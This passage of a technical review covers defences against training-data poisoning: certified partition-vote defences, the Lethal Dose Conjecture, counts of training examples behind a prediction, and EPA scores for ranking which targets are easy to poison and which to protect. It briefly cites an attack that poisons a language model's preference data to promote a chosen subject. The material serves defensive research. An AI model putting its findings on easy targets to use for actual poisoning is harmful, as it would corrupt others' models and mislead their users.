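The method works well for digits, which a network can learn from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, even 50 parts reduce accuracy to about 70%, compared with at least 88% for the ordinary networks in the EPA experiments. The median certificate of nine covers only four altered images, but the smallest budget in the gradient-matching experiments on dogs was 50.

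Covering a 1% budget of 500 altered images would require a certificate of 1,000, and therefore at least 2,000 networks that all agree, each trained on about 25 images. No CIFAR-10 image is likely to get such a certificate, however hard it is to poison in practice, so the lack of one is not evidence that an image is vulnerable.

### Certificates since then

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) divides the data more finely and combines the pieces into larger, overlapping training sets. This raises the share of certified CIFAR-10 images by up to 3.87 percentage points at the same clean accuracy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) still describes partition-based methods as the state of the art against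 general poisoning.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues improve on the standard certificate for attackers who change only labels. The standard certificate assumes that one changed label is enough to change a network's vote. They instead calculate how many labels an attacker would have to flip to change each vote, and then find the fewest flips that would overturn the majority. In the example of 140 votes to 60, the attacker would have to change 41 votes. If each took at least three flips, the attack would need at least 123.

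In one of Mohgaonkar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the median certificate was 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000, so dividing the data further weakened the guarantee. Levine and Feizi had certified a higher median, 392 flips with 1,000 parts, using a variant in which every network also learns from the full set of images without labels. The two teams used different base models and defined the median slightly differently. With a single model trained on all the data, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could still certify some images against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training set, while Levine and Feizi could certify none beyond 500.

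These newer results are exact only for infinitely wide networks. They also do not apply to clean-label poisoning, which changes no labels.

It is hard to measure how far certificates understate real resistance. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which calls its certificates "inherently conservative", tests an attack that tampers with 10% of a language model's preference data to promote a chosen subject. With "Trump" as the subject, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% of the time against a vote of 20 models, but it was not designed to attack a vote. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) similarly finds that an attack crafted on a single network mostly fails against an ensemble, and it describes attacks tailored to ensembles as an open problem. Without such attacks,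 nobody can say how much of the gap between certified and observed resistance comes from loose certificates and how much from weak attacks.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Partitioning the data also led to a theoretical argument that harder examples should be easier to poison. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider the smallest number $n$ of clean training examples from which any learning method can classify a given test example correctly with some fixed probability, say 90%. They conjecture that with a training set of $N$ examples, an attacker can defeat every method by changing, on average, a number of examples proportional to

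$$\frac{N}{n}.$$

An attacker defeats a method if the method predicts the correct class no more often than random guessing would. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and may insert and delete any examples.

Intuitively, if one in every $n$ training examples is poisoned, a random sample of $n$ examples will contain one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs $n$ examples to learn the task therefore cannot rely on getting a clean sample of that size.

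Suppose a learner needs 100 examples to classify one CIFAR-10 image and 5,000 to classify another. With 50,000 training images, $N/n$ is 500 for the first and 10 for the second. Under the conjecture, the first image should tolerate about 50 times as many poisons as the second, but the constant of proportionality needed to predict either number is unknown. Wang and colleagues state the conjecture for each test example separately because examples differ in difficulty. In handwritten digits, a 1 is usually easier to learn than a 6, 8 or 9.

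They analyse three idealized problems. In the first, the learner already knows which examples belong together and only has to learn the name of each of $k$ classes. This takes on the order of $k$ examples, and poisoning about $1/k$ of the data defeats any method. In the second, the learner has to memorize the labels of $m$ unrelated inputs, which takes on the order of $m$ examples, and the attacker has to poison about $1/m$ of the data. In the third, each of $k$ classes is a round Gaussian cloud of points, and the learner has to find the centre closest to the target.

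The general argument compares the true data distribution with a plausible alternative in which the target's correct class is different. Let $\delta$ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ clean examples to tell the two distributions apart. They also prove that an attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing $\delta N$ examples on average. If about $1/\delta$ examples are also enough for the learner, then $n$ is about $1/\delta$ and the attacker needs about $N/n$ changes.

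In the first two problems they are enough, because the learner only has to see the relevant class or input once. The Gaussian case is less clear because the result for clean data gives only a minimum for $n$, on the order of $k/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small when the target is almost equally far from the two nearest centres. Telling such centres apart by averaging takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ examples per class, so $n$ should be larger than this minimum. The attack in the proof changes about $\Delta N/k$ examples, which would then be about $1/\Delta$ times $N/n$. Targets closer to the boundary are still harder to learn and easier to poison, but the published bounds do not establish the exact inverse relationship for the closest ones.

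For deep networks and real images, the relationship remains a conjecture, and it limits only how many poisons the best possible learning method can tolerate. An ordinary network may tolerate far fewer than $N/n$ poisons, so an example that is easy to learn is not necessarily hard to poison. This is compatible with the finding that some planes with very high EPAs are still easy targets. The conjecture also doesn't distinguish between poison classes, since the attacker only has to make the correct prediction unreliable.

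EPA is at best an indirect measure of $n$. It measures how reliably networks learn an example from the whole training set, while $n$ is the number of examples needed to learn it at all. Researchers could get closer to $n$ by training networks on random subsets of different sizes and finding the smallest size at which most of them classify the target correctly. That size would be an upper limit on $n$, because another learning method might need fewer examples.

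The votes in Deep Partition Aggregation already provide part of this information. With $k$ parts, each network learns from about $N/k$ examples, so the vote measures how reliably the method can classify the target from that many. In the example of 140 votes to 60, the winner leads by 80 votes, or 40% of the total, and half of that lead is the certificate of 40. If the conjecture is true and the networks learn as efficiently as possible, no defence can do better by more than a constant factor.

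Wang and colleagues tested the practical side of this idea by training the networks with stronger data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images so that the networks learn more from each one. On CIFAR-10, the networks then needed only half as much data to reach the same accuracy, so the researchers could double the number of parts, and the certificates roughly doubled. On a data set of German traffic signs, the certificates more than tripled. These experiments show how to get larger certificates, but they do not test the conjecture's claim that no other defence could do much better.

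### Attackers whose budget grows with the data

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, study when a learner can still predict most test examples correctly if the attacker knows each one in advance. This depends on how the attacker's budget grows with the size of the training set.

If the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the training set, every class of models that can be learned from clean data can still be learned with certificates. The proof draws on Levine and Feizi's method, and the learner may have to output a model from outside the original class. For example, a budget equal to the square root of the training set's size allows 100 changes among 10,000 examples and 1,000 among a million, so the share the attacker can change falls from 1% to 0.1%.

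This guarantee can fail if the poison budget is a fixed share of the data, such as 1%. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, the attacker may be able to raise the expected error to 100%. Collecting more data therefore does not guarantee protection if the attacker's contribution grows in proportion.

The share an attacker needs can also be very small. When the data are spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, a share on the order of $1/\sqrt d$ is enough to prevent reliable learning of a linear boundary. Most points on such a sphere lie within about $1/\sqrt d$ of any given plane through its centre, so nearly every test example has a small margin.

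Gao and colleagues also found in experiments that high-accuracy models, such as convolutional networks, were more vulnerable than simpler ones. They suggest that models that memorize their training data may be easier to mislead about a single example. Their theory concerns the average over test examples, so it cannot identify which examples are vulnerable, whereas a proven version of the Lethal Dose Conjecture might.

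### Counting the examples behind a prediction

Another way to rate a test example is by the size of the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change its predicted class. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) call this set the example's data support.

Trying every possible set is infeasible, so they first trained up to 300,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they fitted a linear formula that assigns a weight to each training image and predicts the margin of the correct class based on which training images are present. To estimate the data support, they removed the images with the largest weights in batches of 10, 20, 40 and so on, retrained, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin below zero. They added 20% to this estimate to be safe.

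They did this for 300 random test images. For about half, removing 250 or fewer training images (0.5% of the training set) was enough. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Retraining confirmed the estimates for over 90% of the test images, so the true number for those is no larger than the estimate.

Flipping a prediction takes fewer training examples if they are mislabelled rather than removed. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images was enough, while removal took about seven times as many.

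*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) reports a similar difference for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The method estimates how much each training example influences a prediction, then selects the most influential examples until their combined estimated influence is enough to change the predicted class. The table gives the average size of the selected sets.

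| Data set | Examples to remove | Examples to relabel |
|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 440.4 | 67.0 |
| Film reviews | 636.8 | 138.5 |
| Hate speech | 411.6 | 49.3 |

The loss function explains much of this. In logistic regression, the influence of a training example on the weights is proportional to the difference between its label and the probability the model gives it. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.85, removing the example takes away an influence of 0.15. Relabelling it changes the influence from 0.15 in one direction to 0.85 in the other, a total change of 1, or nearly seven times the change from removal.

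In the relabelling paper, the researchers relabelled the selected examples and retrained, which flipped between 39% and 87% of the predictions, depending on the data set and the features. These results are weaker than the abstract's claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points "can always flip a prediction".

Neither count directly gives the number of poisons in a clean-label attack, where the attacker alters images of the poison class. The training images that support a prediction tend to belong to the target's own class, so the attacker leaves most of them in place. Also, removing them makes the model misclassify the target, but not necessarily as the poison class.

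### Does confidence predict the count?

A removal count can add information beyond the model's confidence, because the two do not always agree. Yang, Jain and Wallace compared them in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023), using logistic regression on film reviews, essays and other texts. Confident predictions generally required more removals, but many could also be overturned by removing a small set of training examples. The relabelling study reached the same conclusion, although the relationship was much closer for some data sets than for others.

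Both studies show the relationship in scatter plots but report no correlation coefficient, so it is unclear how much a defender would gain by computing the count. The plots also omit predictions for which the search found no set. With one type of text feature, the removal search succeeded for 90% of tweets but only 9% of essays. The omitted predictions may be among the hardest to change, and leaving them out could make the relationship with confidence look weaker than it is.

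In one example from the removal study, the model wrongly classified a favourable film review as negative, and removing a single training review reversed the prediction. The two reviews shared words such as "sex" and "drugs" but had little else in common. A confidence score could not have identified that training review, so removal counts are useful for someone who wants to check or challenge a particular prediction.

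### Which method to use

A successful attack gives an upper limit on the smallest budget that can change a prediction, and a certificate gives a proven lower limit. Suppose a certificate covers 20 altered images and an attack succeeds with 300, for the same model and target. The smallest sufficient budget is then between 21 and 300. A failed attack would not raise the lower limit, because a better attack might succeed. EPA does not change either limit because it only ranks the target relative to others.

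Both limits have to apply to the same model. A certificate from Deep Partition Aggregation applies to a vote among networks that are each trained on a small part of the data. It does not cover an ordinary network trained on all the data, even if that network gives the same answer as the vote.

Certificates are the better choice when a developer needs a guarantee against unknown attacks, expects only a few poisons and can accept lower accuracy. They suit tasks that a network can learn from little data, or models that train only a small final layer on features from a trusted source. They can also take little compute. Levine and Feizi trained their 50 CIFAR-10 networks in about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, and the networks produced certificates for the whole test set.

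Removal and relabelling counts are more useful when a defender wants to know which training examples to check by hand. For logistic regression, the relabelling search takes less than a third of a second per prediction. For deep networks, datamodels require far too much compute for a routine check, and EPA is more practical if the defender only wants to rank many test examples.

None of these studies compares certificates with EPA or a similar score. The comparison would take fairly little compute, because both methods can score every test image without an attack. A researcher could rank 200 random targets by EPA and by the winner's lead in the vote, then check which ranking better predicts the success of attacks on an ordinary network. The vote might do better because it measures how much a prediction depends on the training data, while EPA measures how much the prediction varies over epochs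 and random starts. But 50 networks can produce only 26 different certificates, from 0 to 25, so many targets would tie.

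## Using the scores to choose test targets and protect examples

A researcher can use the scores to choose which targets to attack in an experiment, and a system's operator can use them to choose which examples to protect. Each needs to know which end of the ranking to look at and how much information the ranking adds to the average success rate.

### Which targets to attack in an evaluation

In the 2026 revision, Xu and colleagues advise researchers evaluating an attack to rank the test set by EPA and report ASR on the top few percent instead of on a random sample. They argue that security guarantees concern the worst case, so average ASR overstates the threat from an attack that works only on easy targets. Following this advice would lower the reported ASR for planes from about 79% to 47%.

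The argument works for an attacker who can't choose the target. That attacker needs to know how well the attack does on a difficult example, which an average hides. But difficult targets are the best case for the defender. An attacker who would be satisfied with any one of a thousand plane images will pick an easy one, so the relevant figure is the 94% for low-EPA planes, and the average over random targets understates the threat.

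Tests of a defence need to include targets that are easy to poison too, because the defence is most likely to fail on them. Stopping attacks on high-EPA planes would prove little, since about half of those attacks fail without any defence.

In privacy research, too, an average can hide how vulnerable some examples are. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) studied attacks that guess whether a given example was in a model's training data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of CIFAR-10 training images overall, but it identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. A tester can also lower such an average by adding safe examples to the test. Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences on highly vulnerable examples, using attacks adapted to each defence. They found far more leakage than the original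 evaluations had, and the defences ranked differently.

They also warn that the weakest examples depend on the defence. Mislabelled images are very exposed under ordinary training, but not in the same way under a defence that ignores labels. For poisoning, a low EPA under ordinary training may not identify the weakest targets once a defence is in place, so a tester should compute EPA from clean runs that include the defence.

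Random samples in this field are often small. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) used 20 targets per setting, following a common benchmark, to test a method for removing poisons from training data. In several settings no attack succeeded. If the 20 targets were a random sample, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. A defence that always failed on 5% of targets would have a 36% chance of showing no failures on 20 random targets.

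*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against altered inputs, recommends recording for each example whether any attack succeeded, because this avoids unhelpful results in which two defences each do better against a different attack. A poisoning researcher could similarly report each target's highest ASR across all attacks, after repeating the strongest attack with new seeds so that a lucky batch does not inflate the figure.

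The right group to report depends on the claim.

| Claim | Group to report, next to a random sample |
|---|---|
| The attack works even when the attacker cannot choose the target | Highest EPA |
| An attacker who can choose the target is dangerous | Lowest EPA |
| The defence protects every example | Lowest EPA, computed with the defence in place |
| The attack or defence works in typical cases | None |
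| One attack is stronger than another | Highest EPA, if both attacks nearly always succeed on the rest |

The random sample should always appear, because without it readers cannot tell how unusual the selected group is. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that poisoning results are highly sensitive to the test set-up, so all groups also need the same budget and training procedure.

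Even the highest-EPA group gives only an average ASR over targets that are harder than most. EPA and ASR were only weakly correlated on random planes, so the hardest planes for gradient matching may well be outside this group, and on TinyImageNet the group was not reliably harder. A researcher who attacks a few hundred random targets can report each one's ASR and show the hard cases directly. EPA is most useful when a researcher can run only a few attacks and wants a better chance of including hard targets.

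### How much a flag adds

Xu and colleagues recommend that defenders prioritize protecting the examples with the lowest EPA. How much this helps depends on how often attacks succeed on other examples. At a 1% budget, about 79% of gradient-matching attacks on arbitrary planes succeed, so knowing that a plane has a very low EPA raises the estimated success rate by only 15 percentage points.

Suppose that a defender fully protects the 5% of planes with the lowest EPA and that attackers choose planes at random. The share of successful attacks that this prevents is

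$$\frac{0.05\times 93.83}{78.94}\approx 5.9\%.$$

Protecting 5% of planes at random would prevent 5%. The defender has gained less than one percentage point from the ranking.

The gain could be much larger against a weak attack. In transfer learning, feature collision succeeded on 28.4% of low-EPA images and 1.2% of high-EPA ones. If 5% of images were as easy to poison as the low-EPA group and the rest were as hard as the high-EPA group, the flagged 5% would account for 55% of the successes. This is the most favourable assumption, because images with intermediate EPA are probably easier to poison than the high-EPA group. Xu and colleagues did not attack a random sample in that experiment, so the true figure is unknown.

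A high score does not justify leaving an example unprotected, since nearly half the attacks on high-EPA planes succeeded. An attacker who learns that the operator checks only flagged examples can choose one just outside the flagged group, which may be almost as easy to poison.

These success rates also assume that somebody attacks the example in the first place. The expected harm is roughly

$$P(\text{attack})\times \mathrm{ASR}\times \text{cost of the error}.$$

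ASR differs by a factor of two between the two extreme groups of planes. The chance of an attack and the harm from an error can differ by factors of thousands, for instance between a holiday photograph and a face image used to unlock a secure door. A defender should therefore rank examples by likely harm first, then use EPA to choose between examples with similar harm.

In the first version, Xu and colleagues also suggest that a risky combination of scores could trigger an alert or a forensic analysis of the training data. A low EPA from clean training is a reason to take precautions, but it isn't evidence of tampering, because an alarm based on it would flag the same examples whether or not an attack was under way.

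### What to do with a flagged example

The protections that Xu and colleagues propose are manual inspection, checks for disagreement within an ensemble of networks, and certified defences.

People can catch an attack by inspecting the target example, which the attacker leaves unchanged. A person who sees a photograph of an otter labelled "Labrador" will notice the error. Inspecting the training data for poisons is far less promising. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *META-SIFT* that people did little better than chance at picking out clean images when the attacker had altered only the pixels and kept the labels. Han and colleagues, summarizing that study, report that professional inspectors missed over 86% of such poisons.

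An ensemble check looks for examples on which several networks disagree, but networks trained on the same poisoned data may all make the same mistake. In more than half of the 900 attacks on planes, all eight retrained networks gave the same wrong class. Networks also disagree on low-EPA examples when there is no attack, so the check would raise many false alarms. The networks need to be trained on separate data, as in a certified vote, but the certificates available for CIFAR-10 cover only a handful of altered images.

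If misclassifying an example as a particular class would be especially harmful, the defender can compute the poisoning distance and the budget bound for that class. A small distance is a reason to take extra care. The usual precautions are still needed when the distance is large, because even the hardest poison class for each true class had an average ASR of at least 57% in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

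### What scoring costs compared with attacking

One set of 100 clean runs gives EPA and DPS for every test image. To get the same coverage by attacking, a defender would have to try nine poison classes for each of 10,000 images and retrain eight networks each time:

$$10{,}000\times 9\times 8=720{,}000$$

training runs, or 7,200 times as many. Xu and colleagues give a time of up to 1 hour 40 minutes for a gradient-matching experiment, but it is unclear whether this covers one trial or all eight. They give no time for a clean run, though it should take no longer than an attack that includes training a network. The table gives estimates for all 10,000 images on a single graphics processor.

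| Method | Networks to train | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EPA and DPS | 100 | At most about 170 hours |
| Nine poisoning distances per image, averaged over eight networks | 8, which can come from the EPA runs | About 29 hours after training |
| Nine budget bounds per image, from one network | 1, which can come from the EPA runs | About 83 hours after training |
| Gradient matching, nine classes and eight trials | 720,000 | 150,000 to 1.2 million hours |

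Computing the distances takes 1.3 seconds per image for one network, and computing the bounds takes about 30 seconds per image. A defender who has cut the list to 100 images would need about 17 minutes for the distances and 50 minutes for the bounds.

Attacking may be the better choice for a very short list of examples, because a hundred clean runs train about as many networks as 12 attacks with eight trials each. An operator worried about one face being mistaken for one wrong identity can run a single attack, which requires retraining eight networks and tests directly whether that method works. In transfer learning, a bullseye-polytope attack takes 66 to 72 seconds, so trying all nine wrong classes for 20 important images would take about three and a half hours.

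### When the defender lacks what the scores need

Computing the scores requires clean training data. A defender whose full training set is known to be clean could train the final model on it and avoid the attack. Scoring therefore makes most sense when the defender has an older, trusted set and plans to add outside data. The scores then describe networks trained on the older set, and Xu and colleagues did not test how well such scores predict attacks on a model trained on a larger, newer set.

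If poisons are already in the data used for scoring, most scores should hardly change, because a targeted attack leaves most predictions alone. The exception is the attacker's target. If the poisoned networks classify a target otter as a Labrador in nearly every run and epoch, its EPA will be close to 0, and a defender with the true label will notice it. But a defender without the label will think the image is among the safest, because its DPS will be close to 1.

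Small amounts of contamination can ruin other defences. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that relies on 100 trusted images and normally catches 99.95% of poisoned ones. When one poisoned image got into the trusted set, the detector caught only 3.11%. EPA averages over networks trained on tens of thousands of images, so one poisoned image is unlikely to affect the whole ranking as much. However, Xu and colleagues did not measure the effect of contamination.

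The defender also has to know which examples to protect. EPA requires each example and its true label, which limits its usefulness, because a defender who has both can check whether each newly trained model classifies the example correctly before deploying it. For 10,000 images, this takes seconds. EPA can still help earlier, for example when the defender is deciding whether to accept data from an untrusted supplier. It can also help when the stored image represents others that will arrive later, such as new photographs of the same face, although one photograph's score may not apply to another.

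A defender could keep the networks from the clean runs and use them to compute DPS for new inputs. A more direct check is to compare their predictions with those of the deployed model. If nearly all of the clean networks classify a bag as dangerous and the deployed model classifies it as safe, an operator should open the bag. This check works best for stable examples. When the clean networks disagree, a person has to supply the label.

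Other defences do not require a list of examples. Han and colleagues compare every training image with 20 that an expert has verified as clean and two verified as poisoned, so somebody must already have found two poisons. On CIFAR-10, their method found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average and discarded at most 2% of the training data. Training a reusable feature extractor took about 30 minutes, and checking the data set took four. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) describes how to identify the attacker's target after training by looking for groups of training examples with unusually strong influence on a prediction.

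Scores go out of date. In the first version, Xu and colleagues suggest recomputing EPA for important examples during routine model updates. Doing all 100 runs for every update would often take too much compute, but eight are enough to see whether an example has moved from one end of the ranking to the other. A new set of scores is needed after a change of architecture or a large change in the data.

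### Helping attackers choose

Anyone who can compute the scores can also use them to find easy targets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 revision, but argue that attackers could already find them by running many attacks, that the scores reduce the work without creating a new kind of attack, and that defenders gain more than attackers do.

The first part of the reply is true but understates the saving. Cutting the number of training runs from 720,000 to 100 makes it feasible for someone with one graphics processor to search the whole test set. No experiment supports the claim that defenders gain more, because neither version tests whether a defender who uses the scores stops more attacks.

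The high base rate of successful attacks limits the danger of the scores as well as their benefit. With a 1% budget, an attacker who picks a low-EPA plane raises the chance of success from 79% to 94%, and one who needs a particular target gains nothing from learning that others are easier. The scores would help most when the attacker has few poisons or a weak method and can choose freely among targets or wrong classes. Keeping them secret would not achieve much, since Shafahi and colleagues had already identified low-confidence airplanes as easier targets in 2018. Publication seems justified, but defenders should assume that attackers have the same ranking.

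### From scores to a decision

1. **List what matters.** Write down the examples whose misclassification would do serious harm, with their true labels and the most dangerous wrong classes.
2. **Find trusted data.** Use data that the attacker could not have reached. If there is none, put the effort into cleaning the training set.
3. **Measure the base rate.** Attack a random sample at the budget you expect. If nearly every attack succeeds, skip the ranking and protect everything on the list.
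4. **Score the examples.** Start with eight clean runs and add more if many examples are close to the cut-off. Label the examples with a low DPS by hand.
5. **Rank by harm, then by EPA.** Compute the poisoning distance for the dangerous wrong classes, and attack the few most important examples directly.
6. **Protect.** Test every new model on the listed examples before release, and have a person review the predictions for similar inputs in service. Don't remove an example from the list because its EPA is high.
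7. **Score again** when the architecture, the training procedure or a substantial part of the data changes.
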